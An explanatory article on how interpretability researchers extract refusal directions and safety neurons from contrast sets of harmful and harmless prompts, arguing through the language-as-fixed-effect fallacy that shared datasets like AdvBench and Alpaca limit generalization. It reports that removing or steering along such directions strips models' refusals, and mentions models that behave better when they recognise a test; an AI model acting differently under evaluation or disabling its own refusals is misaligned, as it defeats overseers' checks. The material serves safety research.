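# How the choice of contrast prompts limits what safety directions and neurons generalize to

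## How are safety directions and safety neurons found from two sets of prompts?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Companies that turn such models into chat assistants also train them to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a phishing scam. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, including the mechanisms behind these refusals. In much of this work, they run the model on a group of harmful prompts and a group of harmless ones, then look for what differs inside it. They usually find a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers, or a small set of neurons, and name it after the concept they had in mind, such as the "refusal direction" or the "safety neurons".

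Developers could use a direction that tracks harmfulness to monitor a deployed model with little compute. If they knew which neurons are responsible for refusal, they could protect those neurons while retraining the model for another task. Both uses depend on the findings holding for prompts that the researchers didn't test.

The two groups of prompts together form a contrast set, and each group is one arm of it.

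### Activations and the difference in means

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers then update that list in turn, using the token and the ones before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 numbers (Zhong and Li, 2026, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*). A 20-token prompt therefore yields 560 activations, so comparing prompts requires choosing which layer and token to read.

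Most studies of refusal read activations at a token near the end of the prompt. Chat models receive the user's text inside a template, with fixed markers for the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. These markers are the same for every prompt, so any difference between their activations must come from the text before them. They are also the last tokens the model processes before it starts to answer, which *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) gives as one reason for reading activations there.

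Write $h(p)$ for the activation of prompt $p$ at the chosen layer and token, $H$ for the harmful prompts and $B$ for the harmless ones. The difference-in-means direction is

$$d = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} h(p).$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three harmful prompts give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and three harmless ones give (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The harmful mean is (5, 2) and the harmless mean is (2, 1). The direction is the difference between them, $d = (3, 1)$, which points from the harmless mean to the harmful mean.

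The same arrow gives each prompt a score, which is 3 times the prompt's first number plus its second. The harmful prompts score 13, 18 and 20, and the harmless ones score 3, 8 and 10. The point halfway between the two means scores 12, and a threshold there sorts all six prompts correctly.

The direction $d$ includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. If the three harmful prompts had also been the longer ones, $d$ would have included length too. The researcher chooses the direction's name, since nothing in the arithmetic refers to harm.

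### Cosine similarity, probes and AUROC

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d, e) = \frac{d \cdot e}{\lVert d \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}.$$

The cosine between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on their lengths, so (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a cosine of 1. If a second team used other prompts and found the direction (1, 3), its cosine with (3, 1) would be 0.6.

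Whether 0.6 is a large cosine depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, more than half of all random arrows would have a cosine with (3, 1) of at least 0.6 or at most −0.6. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all random arrows are close to perpendicular. Zhong and Li checked this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and every cosine that involved a random direction was below 0.045 in absolute value. Their refusal direction had a cosine of −0.28 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama with a direction extracted from prompts that tell the model to take on a compliant persona. They call these two directions approximately orthogonal, which is true on a scale that ends at 1, but the overlap is still several times what chance produces. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it both to 1 and to the cosines of random directions.

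A linear probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on activations. It computes

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the predictions fit the labels. The weights form a direction too, but in general a different one from $d$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the statistical reason. For one standard probe, the linear discriminant, the weights are

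$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1} d,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ describes how the numbers in an activation vary together among prompts of the same arm.

In the toy example, the two numbers tend to rise and fall together within each arm, and the formula gives weights proportional to (5, −1). The second number gets a negative weight even though it is higher on average for harmful prompts (2 against 1). Subtracting a little of it cancels some of the variation it shares with the first number, which helps the classifier. A negative weight therefore doesn't mean that the number is lower for harmful prompts.

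The two usual measures of a classifier are accuracy and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose the old direction (3, 1) gives three new harmful prompts scores of 14, 9 and 16, and three new harmless ones 4, 11 and 7. The threshold of 12 classifies five of the six correctly, an accuracy of 83%. AUROC doesn't use a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case (here a harmful prompt) scores above a random negative one. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 9 against 11, so the AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

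Accuracy can fall on new prompts even when the AUROC stays the same. Suppose wrapping the same six requests in a role-play story raises every score by 9. All six scores are now above the threshold of 12, so the classifier labels every request harmful and accuracy drops to 50%. The AUROC is still 0.89 because the direction ranks the prompts as well as before, and only the threshold is in the wrong place.

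### Steering and the refusal direction

A probe can show that activations contain information about harm. It cannot show that the model makes any use of it. For that, researchers intervene. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs,

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength, or removes the direction from them. In the toy example, adding $d$ once to the average harmless activation (2, 1) gives (5, 2), the average harmful one. Whether a real model then behaves as if the request were harmful is something to find out by letting it write and counting the refusals.

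In the founding example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and computed a difference in means at every layer and every closing template token. With five token positions, as Siu and colleagues use, a 32-layer model has 160 candidate directions. They tested the candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind, looking for one that strongly affected refusal and changed little else. In all 13 models, removing the chosen direction lowered refusal of harmful requests, and adding it raised refusal of harmless ones.

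They chose the direction for what it does to behaviour. How well it sorts prompts played no part in the choice.

### Where the prompts come from

Arditi and colleagues pooled their 128 harmful prompts from three public collections: AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, both from research on attacks against chat models, and TDC2023, from a competition on detecting hidden or harmful behaviour in models. The harmful validation prompts came from HarmBench, a test suite for attacks and defences, and 100 harmful test prompts came from JailbreakBench. The harmless prompts at every stage came from Alpaca, a dataset for training assistants on everyday instructions, such as naming two benefits of going to college.

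The harmful prompts came from different sources in fitting and testing, which is a strength of the paper. The change from TDC2023 to HarmBench is smaller than it appears, though, because Mantas Mazeika is the first author of both. The harmless prompts came from the same source throughout. Arditi and colleagues also filtered the validation and test prompts, dropping harmful ones that the model seemed unlikely to refuse and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This filtering gives a clean measurement of refusal, but it leaves out most of the prompts that could distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

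Later papers have used mostly the same sources. Examples are Siu and colleagues (2025), Zhong and Li (2026), *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026), and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added one more collection, BeaverTails, to search for safety neurons in models that accept both images and text.

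| Study | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Prompts per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 | Alpaca | 128 |
| Siu and colleagues, 2025 | AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023, HarmBench | Alpaca | 180 |
| Li and colleagues on steering vectors, 2026 | AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023, HarmBench | Alpaca | 128 |
| Zhong and Li, 2026 | AdvBench | Alpaca | 450 |
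| Li and colleagues on image-and-text models, 2026 | AdvBench, HarmBench, BeaverTails | Alpaca | 900, a fifth of them for validation |
| *Identically Trained Language Models*, 2026 | AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 | Alpaca | 256 |

AdvBench and Alpaca appear in every row, but some papers not listed here use other datasets. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) took their harmful prompts from three other collections and their harmless ones from Natural Reasoning, a set of reasoning questions, so the two arms still come from different datasets. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) drew both arms from a single dataset, WildJailbreak, which has harmful and harmless prompts in both plain and adversarial styles.

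Results are easier to compare when papers use the same prompts. But if several papers agree about "the refusal direction", that agreement may reflect their shared use of AdvBench and Alpaca, and the finding could fail to generalize to other prompts. Readers can easily overlook the choice of prompts because, as *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) puts it, "the wording never appears in the reported number".

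### How researchers select neurons

A direction usually involves all the numbers in an activation, but some researchers look for individual units instead. In the feed-forward part of a layer, each unit multiplies the incoming activation by its own column of weights to produce one number, so some papers that report "safety neurons" count units and others count rows or columns of weights.

One way to select neurons is by probe weight. Behrouzi and colleagues record each unit's highest value anywhere in the prompt, train a probe for each layer to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, and keep the units whose weights are positive and unusually large for that layer. This rule can discard units that are more active on harmful prompts, such as the second unit in the toy example, where the weights are (5, −1). Among thousands of correlated units, each unit's weight depends on which others vary with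 it in the chosen prompts.

The alternative is to disable a neuron and see what changes. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores each neuron by how much the model's internal representation of a harmful prompt changes without it. The method keeps only the neurons that rank high for every harmful prompt in the set, so adding a prompt can only shrink the selection or leave it unchanged.

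The study of image-and-text models by Li, Zhang and colleagues combines both methods, because a probe can find units correlated with refusal but cannot show that they cause it. In each of ten models, the probe narrowed roughly a million units to about 2,000 candidates. The researchers then intervened on the highest-ranked candidates one at a time and measured whether the model became less likely to open with a refusal. After three rounds, they had confirmed an average of 88 neurons per model. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses a third method, selecting the neurons that push activations furthest along the refusal direction, so its selection depends on the prompts used to find that direction.

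### Three meanings of "it generalizes"

When a paper reports that a direction or a set of neurons generalizes to new prompts, it may mean any of three things:

- Researchers who start over with different prompts arrive at the same direction or the same neurons. For directions the measure is cosine similarity. For neurons it is usually intersection over union (IoU), the number of neurons in all the selections divided by the number in any of them. Two selections of three neurons that share two have an IoU of 2/4, or 0.5.
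- The original direction or neurons still separate new harmful prompts from new harmless ones. The measure is accuracy or AUROC.
- Changing the original direction or neurons still changes what the model does on new prompts. The measure is a behavioural one, such as the refusal rate.

Li, Su and colleagues call finding the same region again "convergent identifiability" and the effect on behaviour "reliability". They observe that most earlier work on safety regions had tested reliability to some extent, but that convergent identifiability remained unverified.

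A yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. Two directions can overlap very little and still both control refusal. In Zhong and Li's experiments, steering Llama along the persona direction reduced its refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, though that direction's cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18. A low cosine between directions from two prompt sets therefore does not prove that either has stopped working. Probes that classify equally well can also differ in how much they affect behaviour. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe refitted on a differently scaled version of the activations classified as well as the original but had half the effect on behaviour.

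In the clearest case, Karlekar and colleagues tested several directions for Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model from Google, on 400 prompts from WildGuard, a dataset they had not used to fit their own directions. Half the prompts were harmful. To measure steering, they computed how likely an opening that fits the prompt's label (a refusal, for a harmful prompt) was after the intervention, relative to the opposite opening. A ratio below 1 means the intervention worked.

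Their difference-in-means direction and logistic-regression probe classified about equally well, at 65.2% and 65.7%. Both came from training prompts whose style nearly gave away the label, which helps explain the modest scores. The difference-in-means direction was much better for steering, with a ratio of 0.018 compared with 0.35 for the probe (lower is better). The direction from Arditi and colleagues steered best, with a ratio of 0.016, which makes the opposite opening about 60 times as likely per token, but its classification accuracy was 50.0%.

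The 2024 direction therefore carried over to WildGuard very well when judged by behaviour, but failed completely when judged by accuracy. The failure is ambiguous because half the prompts in the set are harmful and the direction scored exactly 50%. A direction with no information about harm would be expected to get that score, but a good direction would also get it if every prompt fell on the same side of a misplaced threshold. An AUROC would distinguish these two cases.

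## What is the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, and does it apply to language models?

Researchers who compute a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts want to learn something about harmful prompts in general. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have argued since the 1960s about when such an inference is sound. Their experiments often compared two short lists of words, such as nouns and verbs, and their papers drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general.

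The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman objected in 1964 that many studies of verbal behaviour "have little scientific point if their conclusions have to be restricted" to the words in the experiment. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a later brain-imaging paper, quotes the remark and gives two possible titles for an imaginary study. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, which is the only one that makes a claim about words outside the experiment.

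Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, took up Coleman's objection in 1973 and named the problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In statistics, a factor in an experiment is a fixed effect if the claim concerns only the levels that the researchers tested, such as a drug and a placebo. It is a random effect if the tested levels stand for a larger population, as 40 participants stand for people in general. Clark objected that psychologists analysed the words in their experiments as a fixed effect but stated their conclusions as if they had analysed them as a random effect.

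*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose that people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. Experimenter A believes that nouns are easier, draws some nouns and verbs at random, tests participants on them, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Experimenter B believes the opposite, draws other words, and finds that participants do significantly better on the verbs. Both experimenters are wrong about nouns and verbs in general, even though each would get the same result with new participants if they kept the same list of words.

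The experimenters sampled people properly and measured a real difference between two lists of words, but they attributed it to the two parts of speech. Two short lists of words almost always differ a little in difficulty, and with enough participants any stable difference becomes statistically significant.

### Tests by subjects and by items

Suppose 20 people each read four nouns and four verbs. Everyone takes about 500 milliseconds per word, except for one rare verb, which takes everyone 580. All 20 people therefore read the verbs more slowly on average, at 520 milliseconds compared with 500 for the nouns.

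Psychologists would usually have tested this difference with an F statistic, which compares the size of an effect with the noise around it. F is around 1 when there is no effect, and with a few dozen observations it has to be a little above 4 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The by-subjects test, F1, averages each person's times over the words and measures how consistent the difference is from person to person. Here it is almost perfectly consistent, so F1 is enormous. The by-items test, F2, averages each word's times over the people and checks whether the difference is consistent from word to word. Seven of the eight word averages are 500 and one is 580, so F2 is exactly 1. The data therefore give overwhelming evidence about these eight words but no evidence about verbs in general.

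Clark wanted a single test that would treat both people and words as random. The exact version, F′, was laborious to compute in 1973, so Clark also gave a lower bound that needs only the two simpler statistics, which Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) describe as the easiest form to use:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{1}{\min F'} = \frac{1}{F_1} + \frac{1}{F_2}.$$

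The second form shows why min F′ works. The reciprocal of an F is the noise relative to the effect, so adding the reciprocals adds the noise from people to the noise from words. If an experiment has F1 = 9 and F2 = 2.5, the result looks decisive in the analysis by subjects alone, but min F′ is 22.5/11.5 = 1.96, well short of significance.

Min F′ was a journal standard for a time, according to Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*. Many psycholinguists later settled for reporting F1 and F2 separately and accepting a result if both were significant. This rule is more lenient than min F′. If F1 = 5 and F2 = 6, both pass, but min F′ is only 2.73. Baguley (2012), in *Stimuli as fixed effect fallacy*, explains that each test works on averages, which discard the variation that the other test measures. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen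 (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, showed that requiring both tests to pass still produces too many false positives.

The lower bound, min F′, can miss real effects when people and words vary little. Most of the noise then comes from neither people nor words, and min F′ counts that noise twice. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) reported these misses in simulations. Researchers today mostly fit mixed-effects models, which can treat people and words as random in one regression.

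### How often the by-subjects test goes wrong

The false-positive rate follows from a short calculation. Suppose that nouns and verbs don't differ on average, that each of $n$ participants responds to every word, and that nobody has a personal knack for nouns or for verbs. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance between words of the same kind and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of a single response. Then F1 is too large by a factor of

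$$1 + n\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_e^2}.$$

If there are 40 participants, and the variance between words is a tenth of the variance of a single response, the factor is 5. Researchers would then find a significant difference about 37% of the time, when the test is supposed to limit this to 5%. With 160 participants, the factor is 17 and the rate is about 63%. Recruiting more people makes the error more likely because researchers then measure the accidental difference between the two lists more precisely. The number of words isn't in the formula because a longer list shrinks the accidental difference and the noise in the by-subjects test by the same proportion.

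Published simulations give false-positive rates in the same range. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) applied Clark's argument to a field where researchers often show participants pictures of particular Black and white people and draw conclusions about attitudes to the two groups. It found that ignoring the variation between stimuli often led to false-positive rates above 50% under realistic conditions. Forster and Dickinson had already found that in extreme cases the false-positive rates of F1 and F2 could each be at least 10 times the intended rate.

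*Power and Type-1 Error Trade-Off in ANOVA versus Linear Mixed-Effects Models* reports another set of simulations, based on real data from 1,590 people who had done an approach-avoidance task, a common test of automatic reactions to pictures. The conventional analysis had a false-positive rate of up to 58%, compared with about 5% for a properly specified mixed-effects model. The conventional analysis's rate was still too high when the variation between stimuli was reduced to an eighth of its real value.

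The brain-imaging paper is the closest to interpretability research, because neuroscientists also compare activity during two categories of stimuli, find where it differs, and name that region after one of the categories. In most of the datasets that the paper reanalysed, the standard method gave test statistics 50–200% larger than those from a model that treated the stimuli as random effects.

### An effect that depended on its stimuli

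These rates show what can happen when researchers ignore their stimuli. It may well have happened in one example from research on risk perception.

Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If it's difficult to pronounce, it must be risky*, reported that people rate food additives as more harmful when their names are hard to pronounce. They proposed that hard-to-process names feel unfamiliar, and that unfamiliar things feel risky. Bahník and Vranka (2017), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, looked for exceptions. For example, people hear more about dangerous criminals than harmless ones, so a criminal whose name is easy to pronounce might seem more dangerous.

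*Processing fluency and judgment* (Bahník, 2016) describes all seven studies in detail. In the first four, participants rated ten names per scenario, half of them easy (Magnalroxate) and half hard (Ribozoxtlitp). The predicted reversal for criminals appeared in the second study, but the same scenario gave the opposite result in the third, with easy names rated as safer. The researchers had replaced two of the names between these studies. They had also recruited different participants, so the names may not fully explain the change, but it closely resembles Coleman's hypothetical case of two experimenters.

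To test the names directly, the researchers ran a fifth study in which they took 12-letter names of real medicines, changed two letters at random in each, and mixed 50 of these new names with the ten original ones. Each participant rated ten of the 60 names. The sixth study used the same ten originals and 40 new names. The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale changed for each extra point of pronounceability. A negative number means participants rated easier-to-pronounce names as less harmful or less novel.

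| Rating | Original names (95% interval) | New names (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, study 5 (572 people) | −0.48 (−0.79 to −0.17) | −0.11 (−0.39 to 0.16) |
| Harmfulness, study 6 (186 people) | −0.15 (−0.27 to −0.04) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.06) |
| Novelty, study 6 | −0.23 (−0.34 to −0.12) | −0.20 (−0.31 to −0.09) |

The effect on harmfulness was clear only for the ten original names. The effect on novelty appeared for both the original and the new names, which makes it less likely that the new names were simply bad stimuli.

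The evidence that original and new names differ is weaker than the table suggests, because a significant result in one column and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the columns differ. The difference was not significant in either study, and it reached p = 0.03 only when Bahník and Vranka combined the two. With only ten original names, neither study had much power to detect a difference. The safest reading is that the effect on new names is small or absent, and that the ten originals have some unidentified feature that makes the hard-to-pronounce ones seem harmful.

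For amusement-park rides, the unidentified feature seems to have been the length of the name. Song and Schwarz had used three easy and three hard names, and every hard name was longer than every easy one. Bahník and Vranka collected 200 new names of 6 to 13 letters. Names that were harder to pronounce did seem riskier, but longer names also tended to be harder to pronounce (a correlation of 0.79 in absolute value). Once the analysis accounted for length, pronounceability no longer predicted perceived risk, but length still did.

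Three other teams had already replicated the original finding, but two reused Song and Schwarz's names and the third used only four names. The replications were therefore good evidence that the finding generalizes to new people, but very little evidence that it generalizes to new names.

### Yarkoni's generalizability crisis

In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extended Clark's argument from words to everything else that an experiment holds constant, such as the task, the instructions and the setting. Researchers test one version of each but usually draw conclusions about many. Yarkoni collected broad titles from one 2018 issue of *Psychological Science* and observed that such papers typically rely on a few experiments under narrow conditions, with almost no discussion of where the effect might fail. As Ball and colleagues summarize the argument, confusing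 fixed and random effects is behind many of the failed replications in the social sciences.

*Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* recounts that Epstein had already raised this worry during an earlier crisis of confidence in social psychology. He doubted that even a replicable result would be "sufficiently general across minor variations in stimulus conditions" to be useful.

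Yarkoni contrasts "fast" researchers, who assume that an effect holds widely until someone finds an exception, with "slow" ones, who assume that it holds only in situations very similar to the one they studied. The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees that the fast approach is a mistake but thinks that even the slow one can assume too much. In *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, he points out that a relationship in a sample may be noise, so it may not hold even in the situation where researchers observed it. An experiment may therefore need both an adequate sample to distinguish the effect from noise and tests in more situations to show that it generalizes.

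Some interpretability papers have broad titles too. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* is a claim about language models and refusal in general, but the evidence comes from 13 chat models and a few prompt collections.

### Objections to the argument

Wike and Church argued in 1976 that researchers seldom draw their stimuli at random, so statistics designed for random samples do not apply. The journal that had published Clark's paper printed *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976) that year. Wike and Church were right that stimuli are seldom random, since experimenters pick words that suit their purpose. AdvBench is not a random sample of all possible harmful requests either.

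But psychologists seldom draw participants at random either, and they still treat them as a random effect. Switching to a fixed effect leaves a poor sample of words as it was and assumes that the choice of words adds no uncertainty, which is a stronger assumption than random sampling and usually false. The objection is right that statistics alone cannot justify generalizing from a convenience sample. *Generalization of Results beyond the Experimental Setting* made this point in 1970 about the time and place of an experiment, arguing that researchers also need logical grounds for extending a result because nobody can sample all of these conditions. *We go to war with the data we have* (2012), a post on Gelman's blog, adds that researchers in most fields have to learn about a wider world that will never be inside the sampling frame. A random-effects analysis of a convenience sample is best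 understood as giving a minimum for the uncertainty.

It can also be unclear what population the stimuli represent. A procedure that generates stimuli also defines their population. Bahník and Vranka's new names, for example, represent all the names that their letter-swapping procedure could have produced. Harmful requests have no such procedure behind them, and two teams may disagree about whether a question about picking locks counts as one. A researcher who names a direction "harmfulness" is still making a claim about harmful requests in general, and the vagueness of that population makes the claim harder to support.

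Raaijmakers and colleagues argued that the right test depends on the design. In the reading example, an experimenter could have paired the rare verb with an equally rare noun. The noun would also have taken 580 milliseconds to read, and the spurious difference would have disappeared. Counterbalancing goes further by using the same words in both conditions with different participants, so a difficult word slows both equally. With careful matching or counterbalancing, F1 is much less biased and may be enough.

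The treatment may still affect some words and not others, a case that Raaijmakers (2003) discusses for counterbalanced designs in *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. Matching can also produce false positives when researchers select a controlled subset from a larger pool, according to *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, because they have a lot of freedom in deciding which items to keep.

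Matching can be almost perfect with language models, because a researcher can place the same request in two framings and the model processes the second without any memory of the first. The comparison then depends on the two framings and on how they interact with the requests. AdvBench and Alpaca prompts do not come in pairs, so this exception doesn't cover studies that compare them.

Finally, a researcher may choose not to generalize. Baguley replies that anyone who restricts the stimuli also restricts the conclusion, which is fair as long as the title and abstract are restricted in the same way. Sometimes a restricted set of stimuli is enough. A claim about the ten digits needs no sampling, because an experiment can include all ten. A claim that something is possible, such as that removing a direction can make a model answer a request it had refused, needs only one example. But a developer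 who wants to monitor a deployed model needs to know about requests that users have not written yet, so a conclusion restricted to AdvBench is of little use for monitoring.

### Prompts in place of words

The argument needs some changes to fit a language model. Given the same prompt and software, a model computes the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences. A study of one model therefore has no equivalent of participants, and running the prompts again adds no evidence. The researchers have instead sampled prompts, at several levels: individual items, the sources of those items, and the framings around them.

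Interpretability researchers are less likely than the early psycholinguists to forget about items. They usually report accuracy or AUROC over many prompts, which resembles a by-items analysis, and they often keep some prompts aside for testing. Sources are easier to overlook. Suppose that the prompts in one arm come in equal numbers from $k$ sources, with $n$ prompts in total, and that each prompt has a score along some direction. The variance of the arm's mean score is

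$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{source}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{n}.$$

Adding prompts reduces only the second term. If a tenth of the variation in scores comes from the source and the total variance is 1, the mean score of 128 prompts from a single source has a variance of 0.1 + 0.9/128, or 0.107. A researcher who treated the prompts as independent would calculate 1/128, or 0.0078, about 14 times too small. With 1,280 prompts from the same source, the true variance would still be 0.101.

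The tenth is an invented number, but many studies take all their harmless prompts from Alpaca, and Zhong and Li also took all their harmful ones from AdvBench. Comparing AdvBench with Alpaca is like comparing one noun with one verb, because each category is represented by a single source. Testing on held-out prompts from the same two datasets does not solve this, because any other differences between the datasets are still present.

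When the claim is about language models in general, models take the place of participants. Arditi and colleagues found the same effect of steering in all 13 of their models, which is strong evidence that the effect is consistent across models. Like an F1 analysis, which tests whether an effect holds across participants who all see the same stimuli, this result doesn't show whether other prompts would have had the same effect. The 13 models also come from four families whose members have a lot in common, so they count as fewer than 13 independent observations.

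Which prompts count as the sample depends on the kind of generalization being tested. Researchers have to vary the prompts they fit on to learn whether other prompts would lead to the same direction or neurons. They can keep one direction fixed and vary the test prompts if they only want to know whether that direction still classifies or steers. Karlekar and colleagues did the second when they tested existing directions on a new source, WildGuard, so their result cannot show whether the same method would produce an equally good direction from another training set.

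### GPT-4 and the mangoes

In 2024, Ball and colleagues applied Clark's argument to GPT-4's behaviour. They collected about 37,000 responses to simple tasks with a single correct answer, such as counting how often "mango" appeared in a random list of mangoes and peaches.

The researchers then made changes that would hardly matter to a person. They replaced the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", made mangoes more common (70% of the list on average, up from 50%), or put the question after the list instead of before it. Each condition had 500 trials with freshly generated lists. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the five list lengths.

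| List length | Question first | Other words | 70% mangoes | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 70.2 | 96.6 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 43.6 |

For the 48.2% in the middle row, the usual formula gives a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.482 \times 0.518}{500}} \approx 0.044,$$

or 4.4 percentage points. Moving the question to the end raised the score by 28 points. The formula isn't wrong, but it covers only the random choice of lists and treats the wording as fixed. As a margin of error for "GPT-4's accuracy at counting 20 items" it is only a lower bound, and the true margin could be many times larger.

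The effects of these changes also varied with list length and model. A higher share of mangoes made GPT-4 less accurate on lists of 10 and 20 but more accurate on lists of 30. On lists of 15, putting the question last raised GPT-4's score from 61.2% to 88.6%, while GPT-3.5's score fell from 61.8% to 55.6%, a drop just short of statistical significance. An experimenter who tested only GPT-4 would have recommended a wording that did not help GPT-3.5 at that length and may have hurt it.

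The study's own sample of stimuli is small, with two wordings and two pairs of words. Ball and colleagues could therefore show that such choices matter, but not estimate how much accuracy varies over all the reasonable ways of asking. They suggest generating many rewordings automatically and measuring the variance between them, which would give a wider and more accurate margin of error.

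## How much of a direction comes from the wording of the prompts?

The directions that researchers extract from a model's activations can depend on how the prompts are worded. Valentin Noël measured this effect in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026) by changing the text around a set of tasks while keeping the tasks the same.

The experiment mainly studies evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved better when it recognised them, so several teams have looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. The experiment includes refusal only as a second check, but the results are relevant to it because Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is also a difference in means. Wording could matter to a different degree for refusal, because a harmful request needs no surrounding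 text to signal that it is harmful.

### Twelve framings around the same tasks

Noël wrote six framings that present a task as part of a test and six that present it as ordinary use. One test framing describes human supervisors watching the session for departures from expected standards. Others refer to a benchmark, a leaderboard or a certification. The ordinary-use framings include a private chat, a production service behind an app, and an agent halfway through a job for a user. The task text is byte-for-byte identical across the framings.

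Combining every test framing with every ordinary-use framing gives 36 pairs, and so 36 directions for each model. Noël computed them for ten small open models from four families. All 36 come from only 12 averages, however. If $E_i$ is the mean activation under test framing $i$, and $D_j$ the mean under ordinary-use framing $j$, then

$$d_{ij} = E_i - D_j.$$

Two directions that use the same test framing share the same $E_i$, so they are more alike than two directions from entirely separate framings.

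### How closely the directions agree

When Noël kept the same framing pair and split the tasks into two halves, the two resulting directions had a cosine of 0.9995. When the framing pair changed, the average cosine fell to 0.3749, which is still far higher than chance would produce.

These activations are averaged over all the tokens in the prompt, including the framing, so a long framing might dominate the average just because it has many tokens. Noël checked this by using only the last token's activations. The cosine between different framing pairs was then 0.3520, and it stayed at 0.9835 within a pair.

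The choice of tasks hardly matters here because every task appears on both sides of the contrast, so the subtraction removes most of what the task contributes. Even a single task gives a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the full set's direction. This depends on how the contrast set is built. When Noël repeated the measurement on a contrast set from Manek (2026), *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, where the wording varies from item to item, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.138. AdvBench and Alpaca prompts don't come in matched pairs either, so a refusal direction built from them is likely to depend on both the items and their wording.

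Noël also divided the variance of the directions by source. 27.3% is common to all the framing pairs, 39.9% is specific to the test framing, 31.5% is specific to the ordinary-use framing, and the small remainder is residual. Most of any one direction therefore comes from the particular framings in its pair.

The average cosine of 0.3749 flatters the agreement between two researchers who start from scratch. For any framing pair, 5 of the other 35 share its test framing, another 5 share its ordinary-use framing, and 25 share neither. If the directions have similar lengths, the expected cosines in these cases are 0.672, 0.588 and 0.273, and their average is

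$$0.273 + \frac{5}{35}\,(0.399 + 0.315) = 0.375.$$

This matches the reported figure. Two researchers who each write both of their framings should expect a cosine of about 0.27.

### What averaging over framings buys

A researcher can write several framings for each arm and average the activations over them. The common part of the direction stays the same. The framing-specific parts point different ways and partly cancel, so with $a$ framings per arm their variance shrinks by a factor of $a$. If two researchers do this independently, and we leave out the small residual, the cosine between their directions should be about

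$$\frac{0.273}{0.273 + 0.714/a}.$$

The square root of this number is the cosine between either researcher's direction and the common part, which is the direction both would find if they used unlimited framings.

| Framings per arm | Cosine between two researchers | Cosine with the common part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
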